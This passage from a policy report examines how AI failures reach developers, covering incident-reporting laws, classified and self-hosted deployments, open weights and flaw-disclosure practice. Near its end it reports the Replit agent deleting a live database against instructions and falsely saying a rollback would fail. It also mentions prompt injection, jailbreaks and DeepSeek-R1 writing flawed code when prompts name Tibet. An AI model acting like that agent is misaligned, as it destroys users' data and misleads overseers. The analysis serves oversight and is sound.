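### Does the law reward a developer for not looking?

Almost every deadline in the table starts when someone learns of a problem. Critics can object that this penalises developers who look for incidents. Suppose two developers sell equally faulty models, and each model causes 20 reportable incidents in a year. One developer reads its logs, finds 15 of the incidents and files 15 reports, each of which takes staff time and may later help someone who sues. The other stores no logs, hears of two incidents from the newspapers and files two reports. Both have obeyed the law, but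 anyone who compares the totals will think the second developer's model is safer.

This incentive is weaker when the harm would become public anyway. A disaster that injures more than 50 people will be in the news whether or not the developer keeps logs, so under most of the American definitions the developer gains little by not knowing. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer, since often only the developer could notice. A company that did no monitoring would have less for a model to subvert and would be less likely to discover the deception. The incentive is stronger under the EU's definition, which includes harms that attract less attention, such as discrimination in hiring.

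Developers' conduct so far does not suggest that reporting laws are leading them to avoid learning of misbehaviour. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule five months after SB 53 took effect, although it expected customers to object. But a reporting law would give a developer with commercial reasons to store less another reason to do so.

Lawmakers can answer the objection by requiring developers to look for failures. Articles 55 and 72 do this, since a provider that never asks its customers about failures breaches Article 72 even if it has no incident to report. The American laws do it less directly. They require large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. But each developer writes its own framework, and could commit only to reading the emails that reach its safety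 team.

New York and Illinois also make it harder for developers to ignore evidence. Suppose ten hospitals have complained that an agent changed drug doses and that patients died. Those complaints may already support a reasonable belief that people lost control of the model, so the developer cannot avoid the 72-hour limit by declining to reach a conclusion. California's word "discovering" leaves more room for argument. But in New York and Illinois the limit still applies only once the developer has learned the facts, so a company that gave the hospitals no way to complain would have a better defence than one that did.

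A "should have known" standard would close that gap by counting the reporting deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have found out. None of the laws in the table clearly adopts one. The standard would work well for facts the developer could easily find, such as those in a newspaper report or an unread complaint. It is harder to apply to content that the developer has promised not to read. A court might decide that a careful developer would never have accepted zero retention, which would in effect ban the arrangement without lawmakers voting on it. Developers might also protect themselves by reporting every rumour, and the office receiving thousands of weak reports could miss a serious one. Lawmakers could avoid much of this by listing the steps that count as reasonable, such as offering a reporting channel, reading what arrives there and following up on classifier alerts.

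From 2028, Illinois also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and must assess the company's internal controls in detail. An auditor could discover that a company had switched off a monitor or that nobody read the complaints, neither of which would appear in an incident report. However, the audit covers the law's section on frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. The auditor can check whether the developer follows its published method for finding incidents, but the law gives the auditor no right to enter a customer's systems and count the incidents the developer missed. A large developer that fails to report an incident or to hire an auditor faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later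 one.

Article 26 addresses the objection by giving the reporting duty to customers, who will often see the harm without searching for it. An employer may receive complaints from rejected applicants, and a hospital will know that a patient died. Customers can still avoid learning the cause, and the article's strictest duty begins only when they have "identified" a serious incident. But they must also monitor the system and keep its logs, so a customer that never checks the system has broken other duties.

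### The tension with data protection law

Both parts of Article 26, keeping logs and telling the provider, can involve personal data. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A log that helps explain a failure in hiring may record the names, work histories and illnesses of thousands of applicants, though the failure affected only a few of them.

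Where the AI Act conflicts with data protection law, data protection law mostly prevails. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise, and the Omnibus repeats that the Act does not affect the GDPR. A customer can often comply with both by recording what the system did without recording everything it read. For the hiring tool, such a log might hold an applicant number, a score and the software version. That would be enough to prove that the scores were skewed, but perhaps not to identify which words in the CVs caused the skew.

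Sending the evidence to the provider is harder. The GDPR lets a company process personal data when EU or national law obliges it to, so an employer that reports under Article 26 has a stronger legal basis than one that reports because a contract requires it. This basis covers only the data the report needs, which will rarely include whole CVs. Health data, such as a disability, has stricter protection. The Omnibus added an exception that lets providers and customers process such data when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias, but only if no other party receives it or has access to it. The employer could use the exception to confirm that its software discriminates, but not to send the applicants' records to the provider that has to repair it. The provider would have to reproduce the fault with invented CVs or find another legal basis for seeing the real ones.

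The GDPR also requires reporting and, unlike Article 26, already applies to customers. A company that loses or exposes personal data must tell its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the bank in the earlier example were in the EU and had no backup of its payments table, it would probably have to report the deletion, regardless of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The authority would want to know whose data the bank had lost and how the bank would protect those people. Neither the bank nor the authority would have to tell the developer that its model had deleted the table.

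## The case for no developer window at all: self-hosted, classified and open-weight models

Contracts and reporting laws are based on the idea that a developer should learn of its model's faults. Some governments and companies want the developer to learn only what they choose to tell it. They regard any channel back to the developer as a risk in itself. Prompts sent through it can leak, and on a military network even the number of requests could reveal that an operation is under way. If the channel also carries commands in, it lets someone outside change or stop the model. That person might be an employee of the developer, an intruder in the developer's systems or an official who can give the developer orders.

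Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) makes the military argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses of it. Companies with trade secrets similarly worry about sending their designs through a supplier that also serves their competitors. Supporters of open-weight models add that a downloaded copy keeps working if the developer changes its terms, closes the customer's account or goes out of business.

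Those who oppose a developer window can also argue that the organisation running a model should answer for what happens, because it chooses the model's tasks, gives it passwords and sees the results. If the organisation cannot rely on the developer to monitor the model, it has more reason to do so itself.

### Downloaded and disconnected models

A model's weights (its trained parameters) are a file of numbers and cannot transmit anything, but the software that runs them can. By default, vLLM, a popular free program for running models, sends anonymous usage statistics to its own makers, not to the model's developer. These statistics, which users can turn off, cover details such as the type of hardware and model, but not the prompts. An agent with internet access could still send data out through its tools, so a customer who wants real isolation must also restrict the network.

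Some developers license a closed model for use in a customer's own data centre. Google, for example, sells a version of its Gemini models for machines with no internet connection. Google can answer the customer's support requests, but it sees logs only if the customer copies and sends them.

### Self-hosted agents that still call Claude

The term "self-hosted" can also describe a much less isolated arrangement. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced one such arrangement, in private beta, on 12 November. The customer runs the server that directs the agent, the database that holds its session history and the machines where it runs commands, and also keeps the agent's passwords. But Claude itself still runs outside the customer's network, as Pogorelec notes in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*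 (2026).

Everything the agent passes to Claude therefore leaves the customer's environment. According to *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026), a reading of the product's documentation, this includes the contents of files the agent opens, the output of its commands and the web pages it fetches. The customer can restrict which hosts the agent may contact, but this does not limit what the agent sends to Claude.

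If the customer calls Anthropic directly, the customer's usual retention terms apply, including zero data retention if they provide for it. Each request also carries three identifiers, for the session, the agent and the environment. They contain no names or content, and the customer cannot turn them off. They could let Anthropic link the requests in a session, which it cannot reliably do for ordinary API customers. Requests made to Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft do not carry these identifiers.

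The customer gets a better record than Anthropic does. The server logs each tool call with its result, and Vonk reports that the server never deletes a session because of its age. If a bank's agent altered some figures and an auditor noticed three months later, the bank could still read the whole session. But when a classifier declines a request, a different Claude model answers by default, and the customer finds out only by reading the session. A bank that reported a fault without checking this could name the wrong model.

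Customers may also have a duty to respond to Anthropic's warnings. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a headline from The New Stack, a technology news site, that customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. That would help Anthropic get a dangerous flaw fixed quickly, but it would not require customers to tell Anthropic what Claude had done.

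Other products with similar names send Anthropic more data. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes running the agent's tools on the customer's machines while Anthropic runs the agent. Anthropic states that it receives the session content from Claude Code's self-hosted environments even if the customer sends its model requests to Amazon or Google.

### Claude on classified networks

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used special versions called Claude Gov, accessed through other companies' platforms. The best account of what Anthropic can see there is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

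The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from contracts for national security systems. Emil Michael, an under secretary, warned in a memo that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He feared Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

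Anthropic replied that it only hands over the model. After that, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the military's prompts. A monitor on Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The ban on certain uses is contractual, and Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it. The government offered no evidence against this account, and the District Court found that the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access.

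Anthropic therefore depends on the Pentagon or a contractor to tell it about a fault. Such reports can work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, found that the model refused some of its prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem. But the agency was trying to get work done and could see each refusal. An error in an intelligence summary would be harder to spot, and secrecy rules might limit whom the analyst could tell.

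Anthropic also told the court that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. This is weak evidence that Claude made no serious mistakes on classified networks, because Anthropic had no way to find mistakes that nobody reported.

### An executive's question

In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces had used Claude, through the contractor Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In a memo two weeks later, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "during a time of active military operations".

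Michael later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The court order does not name the operation or the supplier, though the details fit the press reports. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the use was wrong or had some other concern. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use.

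A developer that cannot see how a customer uses its model can still ask the customer. In this case, the Pentagon listed the developer's question among its reasons for treating the developer as a threat. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask, even when they only want to know whether the model worked.

According to Michael, Anthropic also proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call it in real time to request an exception to one of the two bans. Each call would have given Anthropic a little more information by telling it about a planned use. Michael described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions. The Pentagon's objection is understandable, because a commander could not wait for a software company to answer a call. A report after the event would avoid that delay but still reveal what the military had done.

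### What the appeals court accepted

Two courts reached opposite results on the designation. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the District Court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had made a parallel designation under a second statute. That designation went to a court in Washington.

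On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's central finding was that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude’s design" so that it would not perform national security tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

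The two rulings concern different kinds of influence. Judge Lin found no way for Anthropic to interfere with a model already in the Pentagon's hands. The appeals court accepted a concern about how Anthropic might design the model before handing it over. Disconnecting the network does not remove this second kind of influence, which any developer has when training a model.

Repairing a fault requires the same influence. Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before approving. These tests are the Pentagon's main protection against errors and sabotage, and Judge Lin noted that the government had not explained why they would be insufficient. If the Pentagon doesn't trust these tests, it has reason to refuse the repair as well.

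It can also be hard to tell an error from sabotage. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried at a hearing in May that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". That describes accidental faults as well as deliberate ones. A supplier under suspicion might hesitate to admit to an accidental fault in case the customer assumed it was deliberate.

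CCIA, a technology trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A contractor that wanted an incident clause in its next government contract would now have to consider whether the request might look like an attempt to keep control.

### What replaces telemetry for open weights

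Many organisations use models whose developers they have never dealt with. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, found that new Chinese models accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. American and European companies often find a Chinese model acceptable because it has no channel back to its developer, and they might never consider sending that developer an incident report.

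A developer can use the licence to request reports. In its policy for Llama models, Meta asks users to report bugs, risky outputs and breaches of its rules, and lists addresses for reports. The policy sets no deadline, and Meta has no practical way to find out when a user doesn't report a problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use and alter the model. The licence doesn't request reports, and it disclaims liability for any damage.

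Users can also post problems on a public issue tracker, a web page where anyone can describe a fault and others can add to it. Unlike a private report, a public post lets other companies recognise a problem they share. But trackers work best for faults that nobody minds discussing, such as garbled output, since a bank is unlikely to post that its agent deleted a table of payments.

Researchers can study a downloaded model without anyone's permission. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported tests on the open weights of DeepSeek-R1. When it asked for code without any political context, about 19% of the answers had severe security flaws. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%. No user would have asked for the extra flaws, and a company that saw only its own code would have struggled to notice them. CrowdStrike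 found the pattern without customer data by repeating requests with small changes, but it had to suspect that political terms might matter.

Hugging Face, a hosting platform, can count a model's downloads and show which other models people have built from it. If a developer requires users to register before downloading, it receives their contact details and could send them a warning. These records don't show what the model does after it is downloaded. One download may supply a thousand machines or sit unused on a laptop. A cloud company that rents out the model can learn far more.

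### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A developer that runs its own model can withdraw it from every customer at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can only take down its own download. Copies that other people have already downloaded keep working, and anyone who has one can usually upload it again.

A warning also reaches too few people, because no one has a complete list of who holds the weights. Many hold a version they have trained further on their own documents or compressed to run on cheaper machines. Others have bought the model inside a product whose vendor does not name the model. All of these versions may have the same fault.

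Even after a customer hears the warning, replacing the model takes work. A software patch may change a few lines and leave the rest of the program alone, but a corrected model is a new set of weights that may behave differently on every task. A hospital that had trained the old model on its own records would have to repeat that training and test the result. If the old model seemed to work well, the hospital might reasonably keep it. The developer can seldom use the licence to require the change. The Apache licence, for example, is a common choice, and its copyright permission is expressly irrevocable.

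As a partial remedy, a cloud company that hosts the model can switch its customers to a corrected version, and a customer can filter the model's output or remove a dangerous permission. The bank whose agent deleted the payments table could give the agent a password that works only on test databases. This would protect the bank from a repeat of the accident, whichever model it uses, without the developer's help.

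A downloaded model's weights do not change unless the customer changes them, so an investigator can run the same model years after an accident. A developer may have retired a hosted model by then.

### Harm that nobody connects

The main objection to no developer window is that the same accident can keep happening without anyone noticing the connection. Suppose a model mistakenly deletes live data once in every 100,000 tasks. If 1,000 companies each give it 1,000 tasks a day, this happens about ten times a day. Each company sees it roughly once every 100 days and may well blame its own set-up.

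Supporters reply that customers should test a model before they rely on it, as the Pentagon does. But testing often misses rare faults. A tester who ran 10,000 realistic tasks would have only about a 10% chance of seeing this fault. Testing works much better on faults that appear whenever a certain condition holds, if the tester thinks of the condition.

When a model's weights are open, outside researchers can run millions of trials on it and examine its internal calculations, which an API normally hides. With a closed model on a disconnected network, only the developer and the customer can do this work. Researchers studying an open model still need some idea of what to look for, though, and the best clue may be an accident that a company has not disclosed.

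A very large customer can connect some reports of model failures without the developer. The Pentagon, for example, could collect fault reports from all its commands and might see more failures than many developers hear about from their customers. A company of twenty people would have too few reports to do this alone. It would have to share what it knows with other users of the same model, and it may not know who they are.

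Customers can report faults without opening a permanent channel to the developer. The bank could build a test database with invented account holders, run the same weights on it and try to make the agent repeat the deletion. If the agent did, the bank could send the developer the test instead of its own records. The developer could then reproduce the fault without access to the bank's systems. But this takes skill and time, and a rare fault might not reappear in the test.

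## The case for relying on outsiders: software vulnerability reporting and its transfer to AI

Security researchers have long assumed that neither the maker of a faulty product nor the customers it harms will reliably disclose the fault. The maker has to pay for the repair and may lose sales. A customer that has already worked around the fault, like the bank that restored its payments table from a backup, gains little by admitting what happened. An outsider who finds the same fault doesn't have these reasons to stay quiet. Researchers therefore want outsiders to be able to report faults safely, and to publish them after a deadline so that the maker cannot ignore the reports.

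Software makers have received vulnerability reports from outsiders for decades, alongside the crash reports that many programs send automatically. AI developers have borrowed much of the procedure for handling outsiders' reports. Outside researchers don't need anyone's confidential data, because they can buy access to a model and test it on an invented database.

### One report, from discovery to publication

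Suppose a researcher finds that a clinic's booking program shows her another patient's file when she changes one digit in a web address. Under *coordinated disclosure*, she tells the program's maker privately and publishes the flaw once it is fixed or a deadline passes. She looks for the maker's security contact, often in a file called security.txt on its website, and sends a description of the flaw with steps to reproduce it. Both sides then keep the flaw secret for a period called the *embargo*, because anyone who learned of it could steal records before the maker fixed it.

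If the maker doesn't answer, or if several companies' products share the flaw, the person who found it can turn to a coordinator. A coordinator finds the right person at each company, passes on the details and helps everyone agree on a publication date. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The US defence research agency DARPA set it up in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted thousands of computers and their administrators struggled to reach one another.

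The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched the CVE list in 1999 because different security tools used different names for the same flaw. With the number, a clinic can check that its supplier, its scanning software and a news story all refer to the same flaw. Most flaws are given a severity score from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit them and what damage would follow. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read every patient's file, but not change it, typically scores 7.5.

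The maker then releases a fix, and the details become public. Two voluntary international standards describe the maker's role. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advice, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing the flaw in between. Many makers also run a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays finders for valid reports. Netscape, which made an early web browser, started one in 1995.

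### What the deadline changed

Under the older form of coordinated disclosure, the maker decided when a flaw could be made public. Google's researchers worked this way for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). Project Zero, a team Google later created to find flaws in widely used software, therefore gave makers 90 days, after which it would publish the flaw even if it had not been fixed. By July 2025, makers had met the deadline for 95.5% of about 2,100 flaws. They took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018 (Schoen, 2022).

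These figures have no comparison group, so other improvements in makers' security work may explain part of the change. Project Zero also acknowledges that some makers prioritized its reports over reports without deadlines, so some of the speed may have come from delaying work on other finders' reports. But the contrast with the earlier decade is large, and one maker responded to the policy by releasing security updates twice as often.

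Critics usually object that publishing an unfixed flaw helps criminals. Project Zero replied that it normally published only one part of a working attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could find a flaw themselves.

AI has since made secrecy less useful. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that attackers using language models find the same flaws sooner and can work out an attack from a published fix almost immediately. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero began publishing every flaw 90 days after reporting it, regardless of when it is fixed. It will shorten the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change three days later. Anthropic now gives other software makers 30 days instead of 90 for the more serious flaws it finds, and 45 days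 for the rest.

### Faults in someone else's component

Reporting a flaw to the maker helps only if the finder or the harmed customer can tell whose component failed. In November 2021, a researcher at Alibaba privately reported a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a machine by making it record a specially written line of text, for instance by typing the line into Minecraft's in-game chat. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and it became public in December while the volunteers who maintain Log4j were still finishing the fix.

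The volunteers who maintained Log4j could repair it, but they had no list of who used it. It was often inside a component of a component of a product. Organisations spent weeks asking suppliers whether their products were affected, and government agencies in the United States and the Netherlands compiled public lists of vulnerable products.

AI products have the same layers, so the hospital in the earlier example may not know which model its scheduling software uses. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, recommend that companies building on another company's model either forward reports to the model's developer or say publicly which AI services they use. In their study of 264 companies that sell AI products, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws.

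### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has turned part of this custom into law. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell connected hardware or software in the EU must report both actively exploited flaws and severe incidents that affect a product's security. Before then, companies disclosed flaws mainly through voluntary arrangements, according to *Get Ready*, a guide for clients of the law firm Skadden (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

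According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw or a severe incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a remedy becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. A single online platform sends each report to a national computer security team and, except in unusual circumstances, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the duty also applies to organisations that look after open-source software, to the extent that they help develop the products.

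Article 13 of the Act addresses the Log4j problem. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains the component, and must share any fix it has written. But Article 13 does not apply until 11 December 2027. Until then, manufacturers must report to the authorities but not to the component's maker. The EU's AI Act contains no similar duty to tell the company that trained a model about flaws in it.

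Little of this would cover the bank's deleted table. The duty to report a flaw applies when a malicious actor has exploited it, and nobody attacked the bank. A deletion might count as a severe incident if it happened in a product on sale, but a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is not a manufacturer under the Act.

### Proposals for AI

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) that reporting of AI harms was ad hoc and needed a structured process that covered more than security. Shayne Longpre and others set out the fullest programme in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Piao and colleagues summarise that paper as calling for standardised reports, legal protection for researchers and relays that pass reports along the supply chain.

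These proposals use the term *flaw* for any condition that lets an AI system violate a safety or security policy, or cause other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone intends harm. An agent that deletes live data without being asked has a flaw in this sense even if no attacker could exploit it.

Longpre and others have since built part of the system they called for. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, coordinators and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while MITRE's had 53. Developers said that to repair a fault they need to know the model's version and how the user reached the model, such as through an app, an API or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name. The survey also found little evidence that developers pass reports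 to competitors whose models may have the same flaw, so a researcher who finds a flaw in four companies' models must fill in four different forms.

FLARE-AI replaces these with a single form. It asks whether harm has already happened, whether someone could exploit the flaw deliberately and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI directs reports of such material to specialist authorities instead. The answers determine which other questions appear. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report or have the system send it to chosen developers, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

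The reporting system described in *FLARE-AI* was an early demonstration when the paper appeared in June 2026, with no figures yet on whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on its design, and several organisations have agreed to receive its reports. It delivers reports but, unlike CERT/CC, does not negotiate publication dates or chase companies that fail to reply. Longpre and colleagues consider AI flaw reporting to be decades behind software vulnerability reporting.

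### Protection for researchers

Finding a flaw can put a researcher at legal risk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the Act over good-faith security research, according to the security news site CyberScoop. The policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

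Account closures matter especially in AI, because nobody can test a hosted model without access to it. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish researchers who follow stated rules. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not.

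In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for others, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). It protects researchers only where a company adopts it. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten US state bills on advanced AI it examined contained a safe harbour even for security researchers who merely use AI in their work.

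### Whether misbehaviour is in scope

A company's policy may invite reports and still reject the ones that matter here. Piao and colleagues found that only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their disclosure policies. They counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each type:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
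| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. The companies most readily accepted the types of problem that security teams already handle. None of the types clearly describes an agent doing something its user never asked for, though someone who found this behaviour might report it as an authorisation failure.

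One of Google's reasons for rejecting jailbreaks, that each one only "impacts a user's own session", could also rule out reports of accidents like the bank's. The reason is sensible when a user tricks a model into swearing, since only that user sees the result. But when an agent destroys its own user's data, the damage may also be confined to that user's session.

OpenAI now comes closest to accepting such reports. Piao and colleagues had found that it sent AI issues to an unpaid channel because, OpenAI argued, they were not standalone flaws it could fix directly. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that fall short of a security vulnerability. It covers potentially harmful actions by OpenAI's own agent products if the report shows "plausible and material harm", but still excludes jailbreaks. The deletion of the bank's table could qualify if the engineer had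 been using an OpenAI coding agent. It is less clear that an agent the bank had built on OpenAI's API would count as an OpenAI product, although OpenAI also invites API customers to send safety issues to its general disclosure programme.

Piao and colleagues say that Anthropic "actively" seeks reports of any safety concern about Claude. But its paid programme for model safety concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects. Longpre and colleagues describe the programme as open only by invitation. Researchers' financial incentive is therefore still mainly to look for misuse.

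### Public incident databases

Anyone can also report to a public database. The AI Incident Database collects failures that have appeared in the news, and volunteers check and classify each one. It held 1,130 incidents at the end of 2024. The independent project AIAAIC and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keep similar records. The AI Vulnerability Database also accepts reports of flaws that have not yet harmed anyone.

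These databases can operate without the developer's cooperation, and developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have agreed to monitor them. They also include problems that disclosure policies miss. Piao and colleagues matched 320 incidents to companies in their sample and found that about 41% involved discriminatory, toxic or misleading content. Only 5% of the companies accepted flaw reports about such content.

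But a database built from news stories records the incidents that journalists notice. It will include a chatbot that insults a celebrity but miss a model that damages a bank's payments table if the bank quietly restores it. Entries may also lack the model's version and the text of the session. A developer can learn from an entry that something went wrong, and perhaps whom to ask, but can seldom fix the fault without more information.

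### How well the analogy holds

The researcher with the booking program can tell its maker exactly which digit to change, and the flaw appears every time. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, and its developer may have updated it since the finder tested it. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack an agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold excludes flukes, but it would be far too strict for rare accidents like the deletion described earlier, which happened once in 100,000 tasks.

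An outsider can instead report how often a fault occurs. Longpre and colleagues describe a trial at the 2024 DEF CON security conference in which participants received a statement of what a model was meant to do, submitted statistical evidence that it did otherwise, and took disputes to an independent panel. An outsider testing an agent could similarly report that it deleted live data in 12 of 10,000 test runs. This approach suits moderately rare faults, but few outsiders could afford enough testing to measure the rarest ones.

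A programmer also cannot repair a model as she would the booking program, because no single parameter causes a deletion. Some faults lie in the software around the model and can be fixed conventionally. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, patched a flaw that let attackers run their own commands through prompt injection. When the fault is in the model, retraining may only reduce the rate from 12 in 10,000 to two, and may change other behaviour as well. The developer and the finder might then never agree on whether the fault was fixed.

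Project Zero has had the same argument about ordinary software. Silvanovich writes that the team and a software maker often exchanged several messages before they agreed whether a flaw was fixed, and the team's new policy no longer depends on whether it is. A fixed publication date would suit models for the same reason. The finder could publish how often the model misbehaved before and after the developer's repair, and customers could decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Thirty days may be too short to retrain and test a model, but a developer could use the time to warn customers or restrict what its agents can do.

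The embargo is harder to justify for misbehaviour than for security flaws, because its purpose is to hide a flaw from attackers. If nobody can exploit a tendency to delete live tables, secrecy mostly hides the danger from other customers, who could protect themselves by giving their agents read-only access to live data. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, makes a similar distinction in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance notice of flaws that attackers could exploit and that have a feasible technical fix, but it classes most of the problems it finds as behavioural flaws and handles them separately. For a fault that is already harming customers, the closer precedent is Project Zero's treatment of flaws under active attack, for which it waits only seven days.

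When competing AI models share a fault, it is unclear who should decide which developer learns of it first. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for handling software flaws that AI discovers, under which a program's maintainers make that decision. But if four competing models have the same fault, nobody maintains all four. Telling one developer before the others would give it an advantage, and telling all four makes a leak more likely. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen embargoes among several organisations leak and delay fixes. CERT/CC has long handled such cases, but Longpre and colleagues found that few AI researchers knew of it.

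### Too many reports, and too few of the right ones

AI has also made reports easy to write. In July 2026 GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Developers that invite reports of model misbehaviour could receive even more, because anyone who dislikes a model's answer can report it. Researchers consulted on FLARE-AI worried about near-identical reports that differ only in the wording of a prompt. Such duplicates would waste reviewers' time, but twenty independent reports of a fault give a developer better evidence of how common it is than one report does. A developer would have to group similar reports and count them, whereas a bug bounty normally pays the first finder and closes later reports of the same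 fault.

The more serious limit is what outsiders can access. A researcher can buy the booking program and examine it at home, but she cannot buy the bank's agent, with its instructions, passwords and connections to live data. She can test the same model in her own set-up, and may well find that it sometimes confuses test and production databases, but only if something leads her to look for that fault.

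## Which channel caught the known incidents

The arrangements described so far differ in whether the developer, the customer or an outsider is likely to notice misbehaviour first. The incidents that became public in 2025 and 2026 are only a partial check on this, because most took place in developers' own tests, although one of the best known happened in a customer's environment.

### The deleted database at Replit

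In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. According to his public posts on X, he had told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. When he questioned it, its replies acknowledged the deletion and said that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

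Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate users' test databases from their live ones. The separation protected other users from the same accident without anyone retraining a model.

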